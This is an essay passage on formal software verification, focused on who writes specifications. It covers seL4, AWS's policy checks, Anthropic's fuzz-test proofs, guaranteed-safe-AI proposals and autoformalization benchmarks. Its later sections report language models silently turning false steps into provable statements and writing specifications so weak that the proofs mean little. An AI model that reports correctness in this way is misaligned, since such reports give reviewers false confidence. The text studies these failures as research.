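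Smith wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He still thought proofs were useful, mostly because people who attempt one have to spell out their model and often notice mistakes in the process. But he thought people should rely mainly on long experience of a system in the place where it will operate, with the proof as added insurance.

In the most detailed reply, *Limiting Program Verification*, Ladkin (1996) denies that every system depends on a simplified model. A program that calculates greatest common divisors deals with mathematics itself, so people can establish both that the requirement is right and that the program meets it. Smith had partly conceded this by calling the relation between model and world "relatively unproblematic" in mathematics. Ladkin also argues more generally that engineers can tell that a wind-tunnel model resembles an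 aircraft only because they can examine the aircraft too. If they can examine the world directly, they can at least sometimes describe it directly in the specification.

I think this refutes Smith's universal claim while leaving the Thule case alone, and Ladkin more or less agrees.

He grants that nobody may be able to establish precisely that the requirements for a missile-warning system or a drug-dosing device match what the users intend, and he calls requirements the logical weak point of a system. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in a column quoted on egdaylight's blog, goes further and attributes "virtually all accidents involving software" to unsafe requirements. Her statement concerns accidents, probably in systems whose builders had already removed most of the coding errors. It suggests that the errors left after careful checking tend to be in the requirements, but it does not give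 the share of misreadings among ordinary machine-written programs.

### What a proof can establish about a machine

In *Program Verification* (*Communications of the ACM*, 1988), the philosopher James Fetzer identified a further gap, between an algorithm and a running program. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure. But a running program is a physical process in a chip, and any prediction of what the chip will do rests on fallible evidence about hardware. Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee how a program will perform.

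Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, summarises this as the claim that program verification is impossible, and offers a short refutation. Every running program satisfies a specification that is logically equivalent to "true", whatever the hardware does, and the proof takes one step. This shows that verification is not literally impossible, but it has no bearing on trust, because such a specification is vacuous and its d is zero.

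Ladkin's 1996 paper gives a more useful answer. If P is the behaviour that people want, the specification can be "either the hardware has failed or P", which can be proved without assuming that the chips are sound. If the machine then does not do P, the owner knows to call a hardware engineer rather than a programmer. Fetzer's argument still means that d stays below 1 for the finished machine, however faithful the specification, as Hoare acknowledged in 1969. Engineers have to judge how far below 1 it is, and if Maurer and Leveson are right about where the errors are, errors in the requirements reduce d much more than faults in the chips do.

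### The case for reviewing the specification

None of these critics showed that d has to be low. People can raise it by reviewing the specification, which may take much less work than reviewing the design. Smith himself gives the example of a milk round, whose specification is one sentence: deliver once to each shop over the shortest total distance. How the program finds that route is much harder to describe, but a dairy manager can judge whether the sentence is what the dairy wants without understanding route-finding.

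The manager also has to judge it only once. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a data-compression program written in the proof language Lean. Its central requirement is that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns exactly the original. AI agents repeatedly rewrote the program to make it faster, and a rewrite counted only if the proof still went through, so nobody had to inspect each one in detail. In one benchmark the result compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a Rust version, although other libraries were faster still. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told Lorica that proofs act as guardrails for optimisations that engineers might otherwise hesitate to try, and that human work may shift towards writing specifications and reviewing whether they capture what people want.

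This can save experts a lot of time. If they spend 40 hours on a specification and agents then produce 200 versions of the program, the review takes an average of 12 minutes per version (these figures are again invented). The experts can also be thorough, since they can focus on one document. But a mistake they miss will affect all 200 versions.

A specification can also be short because it leaves out requirements. For example, a program that returns its input unchanged when compressing and decompressing satisfies lean-zip's round-trip requirement but saves no space. Benchmarks of size and speed would reveal this immediately, so the project needs them as well as the proof.

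The real disagreement is over how many specifications are short. De Millo and colleagues thought that only textbook algorithms had tidy ones. They reported that the payroll of the French national railways required more than 3,000 pay rates, and that specifications for real systems were often about as long as the systems themselves. Joshua Turner, another of the 1979 correspondents, argued that a machine-readable specification is a second program, with as many opportunities for mistakes. That seems right for a payroll, because a reviewer could make a mistake on any of the 3,000 rates, whatever language they are written in.

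Reuse is the better argument for long specifications. Communications of the ACM's *It's the Specification, Stupid!* calls specification the Achilles' heel of formal verification, and finds errors there at least as often as in the implementation. It proposes a shared set of "big" specifications for components that almost everyone uses, such as operating-system kernels, cryptographic libraries and databases. It estimates that eight to ten of them would take 100 to 120 person-years, or 10 to 15 each. That is a lot of work, but many projects could share it, and many users would have a reason to look for mistakes. De Millo and colleagues thought theorems gained their credibility in much the same way.

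### Guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, apply this argument to AI systems themselves. They propose building artificial general intelligence (AGI) that provably satisfies requirements specified by people. The AI would have to supply a safety proof with each action it recommends, and people would rely on the proof without needing to understand how the AI works. They call this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI.

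In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described what he called a toy example. A neural network learned to add numbers, an automated tool extracted its algorithm as Python code, and his group proved in the verification language Dafny that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers that were not in the network's training data. The specification for addition is undisputed, like the one for Ladkin's greatest common divisors, so the example supports the claim that people can obtain proofs about learned algorithms but not that they can specify safety.

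*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines a wider family of approaches with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. The paper proposes that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety, as those who run critical infrastructure already must. The proposal has a clear advantage over the system at Thule because the world model is written down, so an outsider could notice if it left out the moon. If nobody notices, the proof offers no protection against moonrise, as Smith said.

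Tegmark and Omohundro claim that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems, but Dickson (2024) disputes this for physical systems in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even if they did, it would be hard to collect data on the starting conditions accurate enough to derive a strong guarantee.

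The difficulty is greatest when the specification has to define harm. "The robot arm stays inside the yellow line" is easy to formalise, but "this new molecule harms nobody" requires a definition of harm to a human body and a model of everything the molecule does inside one. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proposals of this sort require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and mentioned recently discovered RNA in the human gut whose function hardly anyone understands. He favours using AI to write verified software, where the world model is mostly a description of a computer, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

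In the comments under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific points and accepted that the slow adoption of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles. He drew a different conclusion because he expects much more powerful adversaries within a decade, and AI systems with far more mathematical ability to help defend against them. That is a good reason to try formal verification. Better mathematics addresses the complaint that proofs are too difficult, which progress in 2026 has already largely resolved, but it doesn't provide the missing measurements of the human gut.

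Another possible answer is to ask for less than certainty. Tegmark suggested in his talk that the law should forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as it forbids selling drugs without them. A bound can allow for an imperfect world model. But the comparison also supports Dickson's argument, because drug companies get their figures from trials on people, not from a proof about human biochemistry.

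### Observations that would favour each side

Researchers could measure d for misreadings directly, using rules whose authors can still explain what they meant. They would have one model write both design and specification, have unrelated authors do the same separately, and count the misread designs that pass in each case. If the single model's specifications caught nearly as many as the independent ones, the worry about shared mistakes would be exaggerated. If nearly all the model's misread designs passed, a proof from such a model would mainly be evidence against slips.

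If the argument for short specifications is right, reviewers with a fixed number of hours will find more departures from the intent by reading specifications than by reading designs. A trial could test this separately for tasks like compression and tasks like payroll. If reading specifications had no advantage for tasks like payroll, De Millo and colleagues would be right about much of the world's software.

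They also complained in 1979 that no objective evidence showed that verification worked as well as ordinary testing. A fair comparison would follow verified and merely tested systems that do similar jobs, and trace each failure to the code, the specification, the world model or the hardware. Maurer's view would gain support if the verified systems had far fewer failures, and Smith and Leveson's would if the verified systems had about as many, mostly caused by bad requirements.

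Developers of guaranteed safe AI could publish a bound on the rate of a specified harm before deployment, then count how often the harm occurs. If the bound were one in 10,000 runs, about 30,000 runs without the harm would support it at the usual 95% level, because a true rate of one in 10,000 would produce no harms in that many runs only about 5% of the time. Bounds that held up in conditions the modellers had not anticipated would strongly support Tegmark and Omohundro's position, while repeated harms from causes missing from the world model would support Dickson's. The method doesn't work for disasters that must never happen even once. Smith raised this problem about the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile shield that the United States was then planning, whose ten million or more lines of code could have been tested realistically only in a nuclear war.

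## Who writes the specification in working systems

If one author writes both the design and the specification, the check catches slips but misses any misreading that appears in both. It therefore matters who wrote the specifications that people already rely on. Specialists write some of them, spending months on a single document. Models generate others from a company's policy or from the program they are about to verify. Still others come from old tests written for another purpose.

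### Specialists writing by hand

The microkernel seL4 is the small core of an operating system. It decides which programs may use which memory, and when each one runs. Its developers, a research group in Australia, proved that the C code does what the specification requires for every input. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. (Donaldson's lower count leaves out general proof libraries that the team also had to build.)

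Writing the specification took far less effort than the proof. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports about four person-months for the abstract specification, which describes what each kernel operation should do. The team also spent about two person-years on a prototype in the programming language Haskell, which a tool translated into a more detailed specification. Tolmach and Klaus write that seL4 took years of expert work on specification before any proof mattered. That fits the team's figures only if the prototype counts as specification, which it arguably should, since the designers used it to settle how the kernel would behave.

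In the seL4 project, the verification team wrote the abstract specification while a separate team designed the kernel. But the two teams worked side by side, and the first stage of the proof led to around 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the detailed one. About half of these changes corrected mistakes in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the proof easier. De Millo and colleagues had warned that specifications and programs influence each other in this way. The influence was worthwhile in seL4's case because it removed real errors, but the final specification is not an independent account of what a kernel should do.

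Experts also leave parts of a specification open on purpose. The abstract specification lets the scheduler, which picks the program that runs next, choose any program that is ready, or none at all. A kernel that never gave a particular program a turn would satisfy that clause. Developers can therefore change the scheduling policy without changing the abstract specification, but a user who needs a guaranteed turn has to get that guarantee elsewhere.

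The team also published the proof's assumptions. The 2009 paper assumes that the C compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code and the hardware are correct, and it leaves out the code that starts the kernel and the handling of the processor's caches. Researchers later removed the need to assume the compiler is correct for some processors by proving that the compiled program matches the C code. An engineer who wants to use seL4 in a helicopter can go through such a list and ask who has checked each remaining item.

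A hand-written specification can be useful within weeks. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a rule in the blockchain Monad that makes accounts keep a reserve so that they can pay their transaction fees. The engineers modelled the rule in Rocq from a written proposal, before anyone had written the program, so their model couldn't contain mistakes copied from the code. They tried to prove that accounts could always pay, and within a few weeks they found that a balance check in the design wrongly covered only the sender. Later they proved that the finished C++ function matched their model.

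Another way to get an independent specification is to borrow one. The Ethereum Foundation works on proofs about SP1, which produces cryptographic evidence that a program for RISC-V, an open processor design, ran correctly. The specification of RISC-V's behavior comes from an official model that a separate task group maintains. Neither the designers of SP1 nor the people proving things about it wrote that model, and many other projects have reason to look for mistakes in it. The foundation still lists other things one has to trust, including the tools that translate the model and SP1's own rules into Lean, and the wording of the theorems.

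Language models can write the proofs without also writing the definitions. They wrote most of the proofs, under human guidance, for *libshrincs* (2026), a C implementation of a digital signature scheme proposed for Bitcoin. Because a computer checks the proofs, the library's developers want human reviewers to concentrate on whether the definitions capture the intended scheme, the security property and the assumptions. They also want reviewers to check whether the theorem gives a useful bound, since a correct theorem might only limit an attacker's chance of success to 90%.

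### A model drafts and the customer approves

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written rules. The design being checked is a short text, such as an answer to an employee's question about parental leave. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* suggests uses including mortgage approvals, insurance eligibility and zoning laws.

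The customer uploads a document of up to 50,000 characters. A model extracts a list of variables and a set of logical rules from it. For an invented leave policy, one rule might be:

```
if full_time and months_employed >= 12, then may_take_leave
if months_employed < 12, then not may_take_leave
```

The service then produces a fidelity report, which scores how much of the document the rules cover and how accurately, and links each rule to the sentences it came from. The customer reviews the rules and the report, runs tests, and saves a version that nobody can change. When the chatbot later tells an employee of eight months that they can take leave, a model translates that exchange into `months_employed = 8` and `may_take_leave = true`. A solver finds that these values contradict the second rule, and the service reports the answer as invalid.

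A model translates both the rule and the design, and only the solver's step is a proof. AWS warns that the result depends on both translations and that a "valid" result covers only what the variables capture. In its example, a student says "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". The check may pass this if the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine. Whoever wrote the policy surely did not want fake notes but may never have thought to say so, which is the same kind of omission as the cabinets in the corridor.

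AWS has since automated parts of the customer's work. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) explains that the service can write test questions and answers from the same document that it drew the rules from. This saves time and catches slips in the translation. But if a model misreads a clause, a test that a similar model derives from that clause may well contain the same misreading. A personnel manager who writes ten tests from real disputes checks the policy against a separate reading. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* describes software that also diagnoses the failed tests and proposes changes to the formal rules. The customer has to approve every change before it takes effect, so the correctness of the rules depends heavily on that approval and on whether the person giving it can read the formula.

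AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises the service's best-known figure, "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The later post on refinement adds that the figure applies to unambiguous translations from natural language into logic, so it excludes cases where the translation is in doubt. The figure also takes the customer's policy as given, so a mistake in the policy does not lower it.

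Even within those limits, the advertised rate of detecting correct responses is closer to *a*, the chance that a right design passes, than to *d*, the chance that the specification catches a wrong one. A check could pass 99% of the right answers and still let half of the wrong ones through. AWS may well do much better than that, but the advertised rate is not evidence that it does.

Amazon also uses the service on engineering designs. Its logistics arm installs charging points for electric vans at its delivery stations, and each proposal has to meet regional regulations and internal technical standards. According to AWS's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance*, an expert used to spend about eight hours comparing one proposal with the rules. Now a portal turns the technical standards into logical rules, and Claude extracts the engineering parameters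 from the proposal. If Claude takes a cable's length from the wrong line of a table, the solver will check the wrong length flawlessly. (With building regulations, the drafting may instead fall to the regulator or to a software vendor.)

The customer carries most of the responsibility in this arrangement. The customer sets the rules and also decides what to do with an answer that fails, because the service reports what it finds but doesn't block anything.

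### Nobody reviews the specification

In September 2026, Tolmach and Klaus responded to a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Cherny had used the model Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the code of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents, in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing concurrent systems. A couple of short prompts produced 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs.

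Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification, so they have a commercial reason to say that experts are still needed. They accept that the bugs were real and call the result good news. But they object to treating such a run as evidence that the remaining code is correct when a model wrote the description of the program, the specification and the proof, and nobody reviewed the first two.

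The distinction seems right regardless of who makes it. A programmer can check a bug report by running the code on the reported input and seeing whether it fails, so even a faulty specification can lead to real bugs. A proof that no bugs remain can't be checked this way, and as Keles notes, a mistake in any of the definitions can invalidate a claim about all cases.

In an unreviewed run, the model makes many decisions that engineers would argue about. Tolmach and Klaus list some of these for a queue that several programs use at once. They include whether the proof should cover memory errors, the order in which items come out, or blocking between programs, and whether it should allow for the computer running out of memory. A model can choose the easiest option each time and produce a valid proof that is of no use to anyone.

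A specification written by a model can also describe the wrong program. SysMoBench, a benchmark of such specifications, describes a case in which Claude was asked for a TLA+ specification of part of etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several servers. Etcd uses a method called Raft to keep the copies in agreement. Claude returned essentially the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

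Automated checks are a middle course between human review and no review. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), agents running Opus 5.5 translated functions of CPython, the program that runs nearly all Python code, into Lean line by line. Before attempting any proof, they tested each translation against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. A function counted only after a different agent accepted the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython, and the work had led to 418 bug reports. About 55 of those bugs could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

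Testing the copies deals with the etcd problem, since a description of some other program would soon give different answers, but it can't settle what Python should do. Andrews and Zhang point out that Python has no precise written definition, and that in practice "Python" means whatever CPython does. When a proof reveals odd behaviour that the manual doesn't cover, one of Python's developers still has to decide whether it is a bug.

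For some tasks, people want a new program that behaves just like the original. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes a Rocq program and generates the theorem that any valid translation into Lean must satisfy. Models then write the translation and the proof. Nobody has to write a specification for each program, because the original serves as the specification. A faithful translation must also reproduce any bugs in the original.

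### Old tests become theorems

The largest project of this kind uses existing specifications in the form of *fuzz tests*, which feed random or mutated inputs to a piece of code and check whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on many open-source libraries. Each test has an entry point, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports how Anthropic and the verification company Theorem turned these tests into statements that Claude could prove.

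The conversion changes one thing. A fuzz test tries some inputs, and the theorem covers them all:

```
for every input b smaller than 64 MB:
    the compiled test program, run on b, exits normally
    (no crash, no memory error, no failed assertion)
```

The difference in coverage is enormous even for short inputs. There are about 1.2 × 10^24 possible ten-byte inputs, so a fuzzer that tried a million per second would need 38 billion years to try them all.

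Anthropic and Theorem compiled each test into a program for a RISC-V processor and described the processor, the relevant behaviour of the Linux operating system and a fixed amount of memory in Rocq. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's small trusted core checked them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the result as proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries after a few weeks of work. The Russian news site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. (Keles's figure of a billion lines refers to the same project.)

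Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files, that could make a program write past the end of its allotted memory. Where Claude changed the code, the theorem applies only to the patched program, so anyone still running the old version has no guarantee.

Because the proof is about compiled programs, it doesn't depend on the compiler, and nobody has to describe the meaning of C or C++ in logic. Keles welcomes this but still considers the trusted part huge, because the descriptions of the processor and of Linux could both be wrong. Each program runs as a single thread, with all its libraries built in. The theorem doesn't cover faults that arise when threads interfere with each other, when a program loads a library while running, or when real hardware misbehaves. It also doesn't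 cover inputs of 64 MB or more, or any function of the library that the test never calls.

The biggest limit is the property itself, since a program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. The theorem would hold for a program that ignores its input and exits at once, an image library that turns every picture upside down, or a password checker that accepts the empty password.

Anthropic's later study, *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), defines a *logic bug* as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules of how the software should work, and says such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. In the notation used earlier, *d* is close to 1 for crashes in these libraries and zero for most other mistakes.

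The exception is a test that asserts more. If a compression library's test asserts the same round-trip requirement as lean-zip's specification, a failed assertion counts as a failure, and the theorem covers the round trip for every input below the size limit. How much the theorem establishes therefore depends on what the test's author asserted, perhaps years earlier.

The project also went beyond crashes in two cases, both of which required a proper specification. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how CPython behaves. To find differences that the proof alone would not reveal, the team ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the interpreter and CPython. The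 results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the roughly 850 exceptions were known edge cases.

### Cost, independence and blame

| System | Who drafts the specification | Who reviews it | Independence from the design | Main human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Verification specialists | Peer reviewers and later users | Separate teams in one project | Four person-months for the abstract specification, 20 person-years for the proof |
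| Automated Reasoning checks | A model, from a policy document | The customer | Separate from the answer, but similar models may misread alike | Reviewing rules and writing tests |
| Unreviewed formalisation | A model, from the code | Nobody | None: it may copy the code's mistakes | A few prompts |
| Fuzz tests turned into theorems | Whoever wrote the tests | Anyone who reads the shared property | Often the library's own developers, but before the proof began | A few weeks for 123 libraries |

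Since seL4, the specification has replaced the proof as the larger expense. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann, whose post *Prediction* (2025) argued that AI would bring formal verification into the mainstream, considers a specification vastly easier and quicker to write than a proof by hand. The seL4 figures support this, since the specification took four months of specialists' time and the proof took 20 person-years. But hardly anybody has to write the proof by hand now. If a model finished the proof in a day, those four months would be nearly the whole cost, so a manager looking for savings will start with the specification.

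The fuzz-test approach avoids most of that effort because it uses the same property for every library, so nobody has to interpret a separate rule for each one and risk getting it wrong. But a property that applies to both an XML reader and an image decoder can't cover anything specific to XML or images. The charging-point rules are specific enough to catch a design that breaks a regulation, but that specificity also means a model can get them wrong.

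Accountability is weaker than readers might expect from the word "verified". Users can't easily sue the seL4 team over a gap in its specification, since the kernel's open-source licence disclaims warranties, as such licences usually do. They do get a published list of assumptions and researchers with reputations to protect. An AWS customer has a saved version of the policy and a record of which sentence each rule came from, so an auditor can at least trace a mistake to a rule that somebody approved. Anthropic is publishing many of the proofs, the specifications that Claude could not prove and the trusted components, and has invited others to check them. After an unreviewed run, the only person to ask is whoever accepted the code changes, and that person may never have seen the specification.

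### A shortage of authors

Most programmers have never written a formal specification. In a 2020 survey by Garavel, ter Beek and van de Pol, 130 formal-methods experts most often chose engineers' lack of training as an obstacle to industrial use. Gleirscher and Marmsoler surveyed 216 practitioners and researchers in the same period and found that the main obstacles included skills, education and the difficulty of applying the methods to large systems. Many respondents intended to use formal methods more but did not find them easy to use. Both surveys predate models that can write proofs, which have since made it easier to apply formal methods to large systems but have done less to address the lack of skills.

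*The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), by the developers of the verification language Dafny, makes a similar observation. Dafny does much of the proving automatically, but users often have to add hints, which require a knowledge of logic that most programmers lack. Dafny's developers therefore built a tool that uses a language model to supply the hints. This works because the verifier rejects useless hints, but there is no equivalent check on specifications.

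Chechik and colleagues conclude from the September 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer-science centre, that writing and maintaining specifications will become an essential skill for software engineers. They acknowledge that the field is poorly prepared for this, because researchers have studied how to use specifications much more than how to come up with them, and the tools are notoriously hard to learn. Participants agreed that informal prompts are a poor way to specify complex software, and that traditional specification methods will have to change to suit the loose way developers work with AI.

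Writing formal specifications is hard to teach. Alcino Cunha of the University of Minho told the seminar about Alloy4Fun, a website where students turn written requirements into formal ones and receive a counterexample when they get one wrong. In a large user study, none of the hints his team tried improved students' retention. Only marking the exact location of the error helped them with the current exercise. That requires an answer key, which a real project does not have.

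Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed gave the seminar a reason to doubt that models can fill the shortage. His team asked human designers and several kinds of AI agent to design adaptable search-and-rescue drones, and tracked how each turned loose requirements into formal ones. The agents produced well-formed documents, but they fixed details too early, carried misunderstandings from one step into the next, and let the meanings of terms shift. He called the results "specifictions". The human designers kept reformulating the problem until its terms had settled before they formalised it.

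These were preliminary results from 2025, and current models may well do better. Castillo-Effen's more lasting point is that people who treat formalisation as translation assume the requirements already contain everything the specification needs. If the requirements leave out, for example, how long a drone should keep searching when its battery is low, somebody has to decide that, however good the translator is.

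## Experiments: models translating requirements into specifications

Castillo-Effen objected that requirements often leave out things the specification needs. Researchers can avoid that problem by choosing requirements that are already complete, such as competition problems and textbook theorems, and asking a model to translate them into a formal language. This translation is called *autoformalization*. Grading the answers is the hardest part, because two faithful specifications of the same rule can look entirely different.

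### Marking a specification by running it

For the benchmark Verus-SpecGym, Agarwal and colleagues took 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition website. The model reads a problem and writes a precondition and a postcondition for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. It doesn't have to write the program. It can run Verus, read the error messages and revise its draft, for up to 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem.

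Agarwal and colleagues test a model's specification by running it, whereas other benchmarks compare it with an expert's reference specification, which takes a lot of work to write, or use another model to judge it. A Verus specification is a logical formula, which a computer can't normally execute, so they extended a Verus feature that converts it into an ordinary Rust function. The function takes an input, or an input with an output, and returns true or false, so they can test it on cases where they already know the correct result.

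The cases fall into four groups. For the leftmost-position search routine described earlier, they could look like this, with a faulty specification that each one exposes:

| Test group | Example | Right verdict | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] with k = 20 | Accept | The precondition requires a strictly increasing list |
| Invalid inputs | [3, 2, 3] with k = 2 | Reject | The precondition checks only the list's length |
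| Right outputs | −1 for k = 24 in the first list | Accept | The postcondition doesn't allow −1 |
| Wrong outputs | 3 for k = 20 in the first list | Reject | The postcondition accepts any position of k |

If the testers left out any one group, they would miss the fault in that row.

Valid inputs and right outputs are easy to find, because Codeforces uses them to judge entries. Invalid inputs and wrong outputs come mostly from "hacks". After a competitor's program passes the official tests, another competitor may submit an input designed to break it. An input that Codeforces rejects for violating the problem's conditions becomes an invalid-input test. If the input is valid but the program answers wrongly, the input and that answer become a wrong-output test.

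Problems have on average 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong outputs, and a problem counts as solved only if the specification classifies all of them correctly. The model sees three of the tests while it works, none of which contains an invalid input or a wrong output, so its trial runs can't reveal that its postcondition is too weak.

### Right programs, wrong specifications

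Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.8% of the tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. Three open-weight models solved between 21.5% and 25.5%. They often wrote text that Verus could not compile, so their scores partly measure how well they know an unusual language. These failures can't give anyone false confidence, because Verus can't verify text that it can't compile.

Specifications that compile but accept too much are more worrying. The specifications GPT-5.3-Codex wrote accepted every valid input and correct output on 76.6% of the tasks. They did this and also rejected every invalid input and wrong output on only 57.8% of the tasks. A benchmark using only ordinary tests would have overstated the model's score by about 19 points.

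Agarwal and colleagues describe three recurring kinds of error. In the first, the postcondition accepts wrong outputs. One problem is to find pairs of numbers with no common factor, but GPT-5.3-Codex's postcondition required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it would accept 3 and 6. Another problem is to choose four sticks that form a rectangle with the smallest possible P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area. For sticks of lengths 2, 8, 1, 4, 8, 2, 1 and 5, the best rectangle is 1 by 2, which scores 6²/2 = 18. GPT-5.3-Codex's postcondition checked that the sticks formed a rectangle but not that P²/S was as small as possible, so a program that returned the 2 by 8 rectangle, which scores 20²/16 = 25, would pass.

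In the second kind, the precondition omits something the problem guarantees. One problem gives a set of rectangles and guarantees that all of them, except possibly one, share a common point. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex wrote preconditions that checked each rectangle's coordinates but left out this guarantee. The specification is then too strong, like the search specification that allowed unsorted lists. In the third kind, the postcondition rejects correct outputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this once with a very complicated formula about overlapping intervals. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on the same problem with a simpler description.

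The models could often solve the problems they failed to specify. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that have a single right answer for each input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification. Asked for a Python program instead, the same model solved 153 of them, or 82%. People usually worry about the reverse, a wrong program with a right specification. When the program is right and the specification is wrong, a proof attempt would either fail despite the program being correct or succeed against a requirement weaker than the one the program meets.

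GPT-5.3-Codex solved substantially different sets of tasks from one run to the next. In three full runs it solved 57.8%, 55.9% and 56.6% of the tasks, but it solved 75.6% at least once and only 34.8% all three times. Choosing the correct specification whenever one of the three attempts produced it would raise the score by almost 20 points, but outside a benchmark there are no hidden tests to identify it. Having a model judge the specifications helps only partly. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own specifications that compiled but failed a test, it accepted 49 (26%) as correct.

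### False statements that become provable

Agarwal and colleagues used problems whose statements are correct. But a verifier can find mistakes in an argument only if the translation preserves them. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether translators do this, using 12,784 reasoning steps from mathematical solutions that people had checked. GPT-5.2 altered each step slightly to make it false, which succeeded in about 98% of cases according to three models that reviewed the results. Each system under test then translated both versions into Lean, and an automatic prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If the translation of a false step can be proved, the translator has *silently corrected* the step.

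The false step about powers of 3, mentioned earlier, differs from the original only in having 51 in place of 45. The translator Kimina turned it into this statement, which Tolmach and Klaus print in Lean:

```
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ declares x to be a natural number, which makes the statement vacuous. A faithful translation would declare x to be a real number, ℝ:

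```
theorem step (x : ℝ) (h : (3:ℝ)^x = 5) : (3:ℝ)^(x+2) = 51
```

Now x ≈ 1.465 satisfies the condition and makes the left-hand side of the conclusion equal 45, so a prover can refute the statement. Kimina was able to choose the right type, since it declared x to be real when Cornish and colleagues gave it the original step, which contained 45.

All four specialised translators in the study silently corrected many false steps. Goedel was the best of them at translating correct steps, but it also corrected false ones most often on the three hardest of the four problem sets. When Cornish and colleagues altered the steps with simple text rules instead of a model, which made the errors easier to notice, the share of Goedel's translations with a proof rose by another 9 to 11 percentage points on those sets. They suspect that the translators correct errors because developers train them to produce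 Lean text that has a proof. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected far fewer errors.

General-purpose models may translate less faithfully when the surrounding text reveals what the author should have written. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Gui, Yang and Shi, 2026) tested seven models on theorems with complete proofs in which one number, symbol or step had been changed. For example, a proof that goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14 and then to x = 7 might be edited to have 2x = 16 in the middle. A faithful translation keeps the 16, and Lean rejects the step. All seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, often restored the original instead. In this example, the theorem and the last line both point to 14, whereas Cornish and colleagues supplied only the altered step and the earlier steps it depended on.

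### Students' own mistakes

Researchers planted the errors in both of those studies, but Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *LeanSide*, collected real ones from an undergraduate linear algebra course. Students wrote proofs in ordinary language, LeanSide translated each step into Lean and checked it, and the students read the feedback and revised their proofs. They produced 137 proofs in 23 study sessions, and people who knew the course material compared each step with its translation.

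The translation was unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and for 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). The numbers are small, but the difference is too large to be chance and is in the direction *FaithformBench* would predict. The translator was about eleven times as likely to distort an incorrect step, which is where the student most needed an accurate report.

Guo and colleagues also traced how this happened. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as leaving out the transpose of a matrix, so the dimensions no longer matched and Lean would not compile the product. LeanSide's translator kept revising its text until it compiled, and the easiest fix was to put the transpose back. Its instructions to preserve the student's meaning, even when the student was wrong, did not prevent this. The other main cause was vague or trivial wording, which the translator turned into a stronger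 claim than the student had made.

LeanSide helps students catch unfaithful translations by translating each Lean statement back into English and showing it beside the student's step. The students' judgement matched the experts' on 83% of the unfaithful steps. However, they had written the steps themselves minutes earlier, which makes changes much easier to notice.

### What compiler feedback does to faithfulness

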